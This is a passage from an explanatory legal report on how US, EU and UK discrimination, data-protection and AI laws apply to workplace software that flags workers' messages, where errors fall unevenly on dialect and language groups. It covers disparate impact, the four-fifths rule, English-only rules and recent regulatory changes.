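1. The worker identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
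3. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt it.

Suppose Black dispatchers receive more warnings than white ones. The practice at fault could be the classifier, the threshold, the reviewer's decisions or the rule that five flags trigger a warning. Running the same messages through each stage can show where the gap arises. If the stages can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice.

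Correct flags can also support a claim. A ban on all swearing has a disparate impact if one group swears more, and the employer must then justify the ban. Preventing harassment is a legitimate aim, but punishing workers for swearing about a broken scanner does little to prevent it. The worker could propose alternatives such as switching off the profanity classifier, counting incidents instead of messages, or using a reviewer who knows the dialect. A union should make these proposals in writing, because the last step of a disparate impact claim depends on the employer's refusal to adopt an alternative.

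A worker who wins on disparate impact alone can get back pay and a court order, but not compensation for distress or punitive damages. Few lawyers would take a case over one warning on those terms. In practice, these claims need a large group of workers, a union or a government agency behind them.

### When language, accent or dialect counts

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has long linked language to national origin. Its rule on English-only policies, 29 CFR 1606.7 (*Speak-English-only rules*, 2012), calls a worker's primary language "often an essential national origin characteristic". The EEOC presumes that requiring workers to speak only English at all times violates Title VII, but an employer may require English at certain times if it can show a business necessity.

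The rule also recognises that people whose first language is not English often switch languages without meaning to. According to FindLaw's *Speak-English-only rules*, the employer should therefore tell workers when they must speak English and what happens if they don't. The EEOC treats disciplining someone without effective notice as evidence of national origin discrimination.

Courts do not have to accept the EEOC's presumption, and in *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993) the federal appeals court for the western states rejected it. A California meat company had adopted an English-only rule after complaints that two bilingual workers had insulted colleagues, partly in Spanish. The court held that the workers had to prove a significant harm. It reasoned that bilingual workers could comply with the rule, and that having to catch themselves before slipping into Spanish was not a serious enough burden.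 It left open the claims of workers who spoke little English.

*Spun Steak* is a serious obstacle to arguing that workers have a right to code-switch on the job, but it is a weaker defence for an inaccurate monitor. The judges noted that nobody had accused the company of punishing minor slips of the tongue, whereas software that scans every sentence could lead to such punishment. A bilingual worker can also obey an English-only rule by speaking English, but a worker whose harmless message is flagged as harassment has already obeyed the harassment policy and can't avoid the next flag without knowing what the software misread.

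Other courts have been more receptive. In *Maldonado v. City of Altus* (2006), a federal appeals court let Hispanic city workers in Oklahoma go to trial on the claim that an English-only policy had created a hostile workplace.

An employer whose monitor doesn't cover Tagalog may be tempted to make everyone write in English so that the software works, but that would be an English-only rule. Ogletree's *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC’s Renewed Focus* (2026) advises that managers' preferences and general morale are typically not legitimate business reasons for such a rule, and that a rule covering breaks is generally unlawful.

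Accent is closely tied to national origin, but employers may consider it when communication matters. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), the court upheld a decision not to hire a Filipino applicant for a counter job because his accent would have materially interfered with the work. The test concerns how well people understand the worker, and a low score from software that can't transcribe the worker's speech is weak evidence of that.

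African American English (AAE) is harder to protect under employment law because no federal statute names it and some courts define race by traits a person cannot change. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), an appeals court used that definition to reject an intentional discrimination claim over a ban on dreadlocks. An employer could similarly argue that AAE is not such a trait because its speakers can write standard English. A disparate-impact claim avoids part of this problem. The worker has to show that the practice harms Black workers more than others, but doesn't have to prove that dialect is race.

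### The four-fifths rule and discipline

The best-known test for disparate impact comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group rate. The guidelines were written for hiring and promotion, where being selected is the good outcome.

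For discipline, the good outcome is avoiding it. In the earlier example of two workers with slightly different false-flag rates, the chances of a warning in a month were 5.3% and 18.5%. If whole groups of workers had those rates, 94.7% of Group A and 81.5% of Group B would avoid a warning:

81.5 ÷ 94.7 = 0.86

The monitor passes the four-fifths rule, although Group B's workers receive warnings 3.5 times as often as Group A's. Comparing the discipline rates directly gives 5.3 ÷ 18.5 = 0.29, well below four-fifths. But the rule compares the shares of workers who are not disciplined, and when discipline is rare, both shares are large and can't differ much. If nobody in Group A were disciplined, an employer could discipline 20% of Group B and still pass.

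The result also depends on the period the employer chooses. If each month's risk is independent of the last, the shares of workers with no warning are:

| Period | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94.7% | 81.5% | 0.86 | Pass |
| 2 months | 89.7% | 66.4% | 0.74 | Fail |
| 12 months | 52.0% | 8.6% | 0.17 | Fail |

The same monitor, with the same errors, passes in January and fails by the end of February.

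A test of statistical significance handles the monthly figures better. The average of the two rates is 0.119, so with 200 workers in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.119 × 0.881 × 2/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The gap of 13.2 points is about four standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations casts doubt on chance as the explanation. The guidelines also allow for significance testing, since smaller differences can count as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant.

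Passing the four-fifths rule is therefore poor evidence that discipline is fair. An employer should report both groups' discipline rates, the period they cover, and the number of workers. With 20 workers in each group, the same monthly rates would be 1.3 standard errors apart, and neither side could prove much from discipline records alone.

The comparison also has to be between groups the law protects. Suppose 18.5% is the rate for workers who write in AAE, everyone else's rate is 5.3%, and half of the Black workers write in AAE at work. The rate for Black workers is then 11.9%. With 200 Black and 200 other workers, the gap shrinks from about four standard errors to about 2.4, so a large disparity by dialect can leave only borderline statistical evidence for a race claim.

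### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory in their own civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Ogletree reports that the EEOC's enforcement plan of 4 June 2026 signals a move away from disparate impact in the agency's investigations.

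Five days later the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards racial discrimination. In the department's view, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it helps serve a valid business purpose, while a plaintiff must prove that the practice directly caused the gap and name an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. This is much harder on workers than the 1991 text, under which a plaintiff who has shown an impact wins without naming an alternative if the employer can't prove business necessity.

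The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It is not a court ruling or a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. She can then request a right-to-sue letter and go to court even if the agency declines to act, according to Littler's *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance*. But she has to pay for her own statisticians, and the employer's lawyers will probably use the Justice Department's arguments.

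In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) calls civil rights law one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated systems until Congress passes new laws. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying that law to workplace technology, so she is also defending her own record. But her basic test, whether a tool measures what the job requires, is also the statute's test for employers.

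The agency's older rules are also on their way out. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the planned dates:

| EEOC rule | Planned action | Position |
|---|---|---|
| National origin guidelines, including the English-only rule (29 CFR 1606) | Rescind in July 2026 | Still only expected on 26 August 2026 |
| Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule (29 CFR 1607) | Final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027 | In force until a rescission takes effect |
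| Affirmative action guidelines (29 CFR 1608) | Rescind in July 2026 | Rescinded on 6 July 2026 |

The August date for the English-only rule comes from Troutman (2026). Such dates often slip, so an employer or worker relying on either of the first two rules should check the current Code of Federal Regulations. The EEOC's reason for dropping the English-only rule is the one the court gave in *Spun Steak*, that the worker should have to prove the impact. Rescission would remove the presumption, but a worker could still prove that an employer's English-only rule, or a monitor, caused a disparate impact.

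The EEOC has also shifted its attention. In November 2025 it removed a section on English-only rules from its web page on national origin, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination*. In a September 2026 video quoted by Ogletree, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas invited complaints from workers who had been excluded from conversations for speaking English. Title VII protects those workers too, but the EEOC is unlikely to build a statistical case for a Spanish-speaking agent whose call score drops without explanation.

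National Law Review advises employers to keep collecting workforce data and to analyse it under attorney–client privilege, which can keep the results out of court. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but it means workers may never see the audits most likely to reveal unequal discipline.

### State rules on automated decisions

State law now matters more. Ogletree reports that 14 states have reaffirmed that they will enforce disparate impact, and four have rules that bear directly on automated employment decisions:

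| State | Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Civil rights regulations on automated-decision systems | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| California | Privacy regulations on automated decisions | Employers already using such systems must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Human Rights Act amendment on artificial intelligence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New Jersey | Civil rights rules on disparate impact | In force since 15 December 2025 |
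| Colorado | Senate Bill 26-189 | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois law fits the monitor most closely. The state's amendment forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as discipline, discharge and the terms of employment, and it requires them to notify workers. Illinois also bars employers from prohibiting workers from using their native language in communications unrelated to their duties. That provision's definition of language excludes slang, profanity and vulgarity, so a worker who jokes in Polish is protected unless the joke includes any of these.

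California's civil rights regulations cover systems that make employment decisions and systems that help a person make them, including a monitor that sends items to a manager for review. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. Separate California rules restrict language bans and accent discrimination. The state's privacy regulations are narrower. They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they may not cover an employer whose reviewer understands the output and has authority to overrule it.

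New Jersey's rules set out how disparate-impact claims work under the state's discrimination law, including claims about automated employment tools. They don't depend on what the EEOC does with its federal guidelines.

Colorado has replaced its AI law with a less demanding one. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) explains that the earlier act required users of AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, and that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The new act mainly requires notice. Employers must also provide a process for human review of adverse decisions and keep three years of records (Argento, Gordon and Wang, *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*). Only the attorney general can enforce the new act.

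The Colorado act may also not cover much of what a monitor does. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, defines a consequential decision as one about a person's access to, eligibility for or compensation related to employment, among other things. Dismissal and a cut in variable pay seem to qualify, but a written warning may not, even if it is the first of three that lead to dismissal. Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026) notes that the act leaves key details to future rules.

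### The European Union

The EU regulates the monitor itself as well as its effects. The AI Act of 2024 classes software intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Vendors must examine their data for bias, document accuracy and design the system for human oversight. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A reviewer who can't read the language of a flagged message would struggle to meet the competence requirement.

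These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category. An employer should check the EU's Official Journal for the current date before deciding whether it must comply yet.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its agents are angry, but the ban does not cover sentiment analysis of written text. Call-scoring software that rates an agent's tone of voice therefore carries much greater legal risk than software that scores her words.

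The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every monitor that processes workers' personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer can't avoid this restriction by adding a manager who approves every score. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. A worker whose pay depends on her call score could make the same argument, though *SCHUFA* concerned a score passed to another company.

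Workers in such cases can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court said this means an intelligible explanation of how the system used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

Monitoring private messages also raises a human rights question. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer dismissed an engineer after reading his messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

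The Platform Work Directive goes further, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, and not ordinary warehouse or call-centre employees. It forbids platforms to process data about these workers' private conversations or emotional state, or to infer their ethnic origin. A human must make any decision to suspend or end an account, and the worker can demand a written explanation and a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so some workers may not have these rights yet.

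EU equality law works much like US disparate impact law. The Race Equality Directive forbids neutral practices that put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer shows that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive sets no four-fifths threshold. Language is not a protected trait under the directive, but the Court of Justice named it among the markers of ethnicity in *CHEZ* (2015). The directive excludes differences based on nationality, so a Polish worker in Germany would have to base her claim on ethnic origin.

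Secrecy can hurt an employer in court. In *Danfoss* (1989), a case about equal pay for men and women, the court held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency and women's average pay is lower, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. A court could apply that reasoning to unexplained call scores that affect pay, if workers can show that one group's pay is lower.

### The United Kingdom

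The Equality Act 2010 also forbids unjustified practices that put a racial group at a particular disadvantage, and it defines race to include nationality and ethnic or national origins. Tribunals have treated language as closely connected to these, but whether a language rule is discriminatory can depend on the employer's reason for it. In *Dziedziak v Future Electronics* (2012), telling a Polish worker not to speak her own language was race discrimination. In *Kelly v Covance Laboratories* (2015), telling a worker not to speak Russian was not race discrimination, because the company did animal testing, feared infiltration by activists and wanted managers to understand her calls.

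British data protection law is now more permissive than the EU's because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions to be made solely by software, provided that people can learn about the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Co-op agents whose calls are scored by an AI system could rely on these safeguards only if a significant decision about them was made without meaningful human involvement.

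### The duty to act on harassment

Ignoring abuse also carries legal risk. Under Title VII, an employer is liable for harassment between colleagues if it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to act. When a supervisor is the harasser and the victim hasn't lost her job or suffered a similar penalty, the employer has a defence if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the victim unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The EEOC withdrew its harassment guidance on 22 January 2026, but Lewis and Heaney stress in *EEOC Withdraws Harassment Guidance* that the withdrawal doesn't change the statutes.

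No US statute requires an employer to scan every message to meet this duty. A monitor may even increase the employer's legal risk, because a threat that sits unread in the review queue for a month is evidence that the employer should have known about it.

An employer also cannot rely on a system that protects only English speakers. In *EEOC v. V & J Foods* (2007), a case about teenage restaurant staff, a federal appeals court said it would be unreasonable to explain a complaint procedure only in English to workers who don't speak it. A court could take a similar view if an employer cites its monitor as proof of reasonable care but the software misses most abuse in the victim's language.

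The same duty applies to the quality of the investigation. In *Ash v. Tyson Foods* (2006), about a white manager who called Black workers "boy", the Supreme Court said that a word's meaning may depend on context, tone of voice, local custom and historical usage. Although the case concerned whether a seemingly harmless word might be offensive, the reasoning also supports a worker whose words only sound offensive.

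British employers have a specific duty to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment. The Employment Rights Act 2025 raises this to "all reasonable steps", which the government scheduled to take effect in October 2026. The change may encourage employers to monitor more, but it is hard to call monitoring reasonable if it leads them to wrongly discipline workers from one ethnic group.

### Whether separate thresholds are lawful

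If a monitor uses a separate threshold for each language, the same score can flag one worker and not another. No American court seems to have ruled on this practice in a workplace monitor. The legal risk depends largely on whether the monitor chooses the threshold by the language of the message or by who wrote it.

A separate threshold for Spanish messages applies to anyone who writes in Spanish, whatever her ancestry. The employer can defend it as a correction for measurement error, but needs test results showing that harmless Spanish messages score higher than harmless English ones. Without those results, an English speaker who gets a warning for a score that would be allowed in a Spanish message has an obvious complaint that fits the EEOC's current priorities. After *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof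 than other plaintiffs.

A threshold that depends on whether software classifies the sender as an AAE speaker is much riskier, because that classification is close to a guess about her race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not take race-conscious action to avoid disparate impact unless it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. Title VII also bans using different cut-off scores by race or national origin on tests for hiring and promotion. A misconduct monitor is not normally such a test, but it could become one if managers use its scores to choose whom to promote.

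According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

In Europe, guessing a worker's ethnic background is itself a legal problem. The GDPR restricts the processing of data that reveal ethnic origin, and the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as voice, to infer an individual's race. A threshold based on the language of the message avoids that problem, but the employer would still have to justify any disadvantage it causes.

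The legally safer fixes change the system in the same way for everyone. An employer can ask the vendor for better training labels, stop monitoring profanity, or have someone who understands the message review each flag before it counts. Each of these can reduce the gap between groups without anyone deciding which group a worker belongs to.

### No case about language monitoring software

A limited search of public sources found no decided or pending discrimination case about software that monitors workers' language. Such cases may exist in arbitration or confidential settlements.

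The closest dispute is a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union filed in Colorado in March 2025 on behalf of a deaf Indigenous employee who had been turned down for promotion. It named Intuit, a software company, and HireVue, which sells video-interview tools, and alleged that HireVue's speech recognition works worse for deaf people and for speakers of dialects such as Native American English. Both companies rejected the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI assessment for the interview.

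In Britain, the Uber Eats courier Pa Edrissa Manjang lost access to his account after failed facial-recognition checks and claimed race discrimination. He received a settlement in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased. His case and the Colorado complaint show how a worker might challenge unequal errors, but an employer can't learn from either how large a gap in false flags a court would accept.
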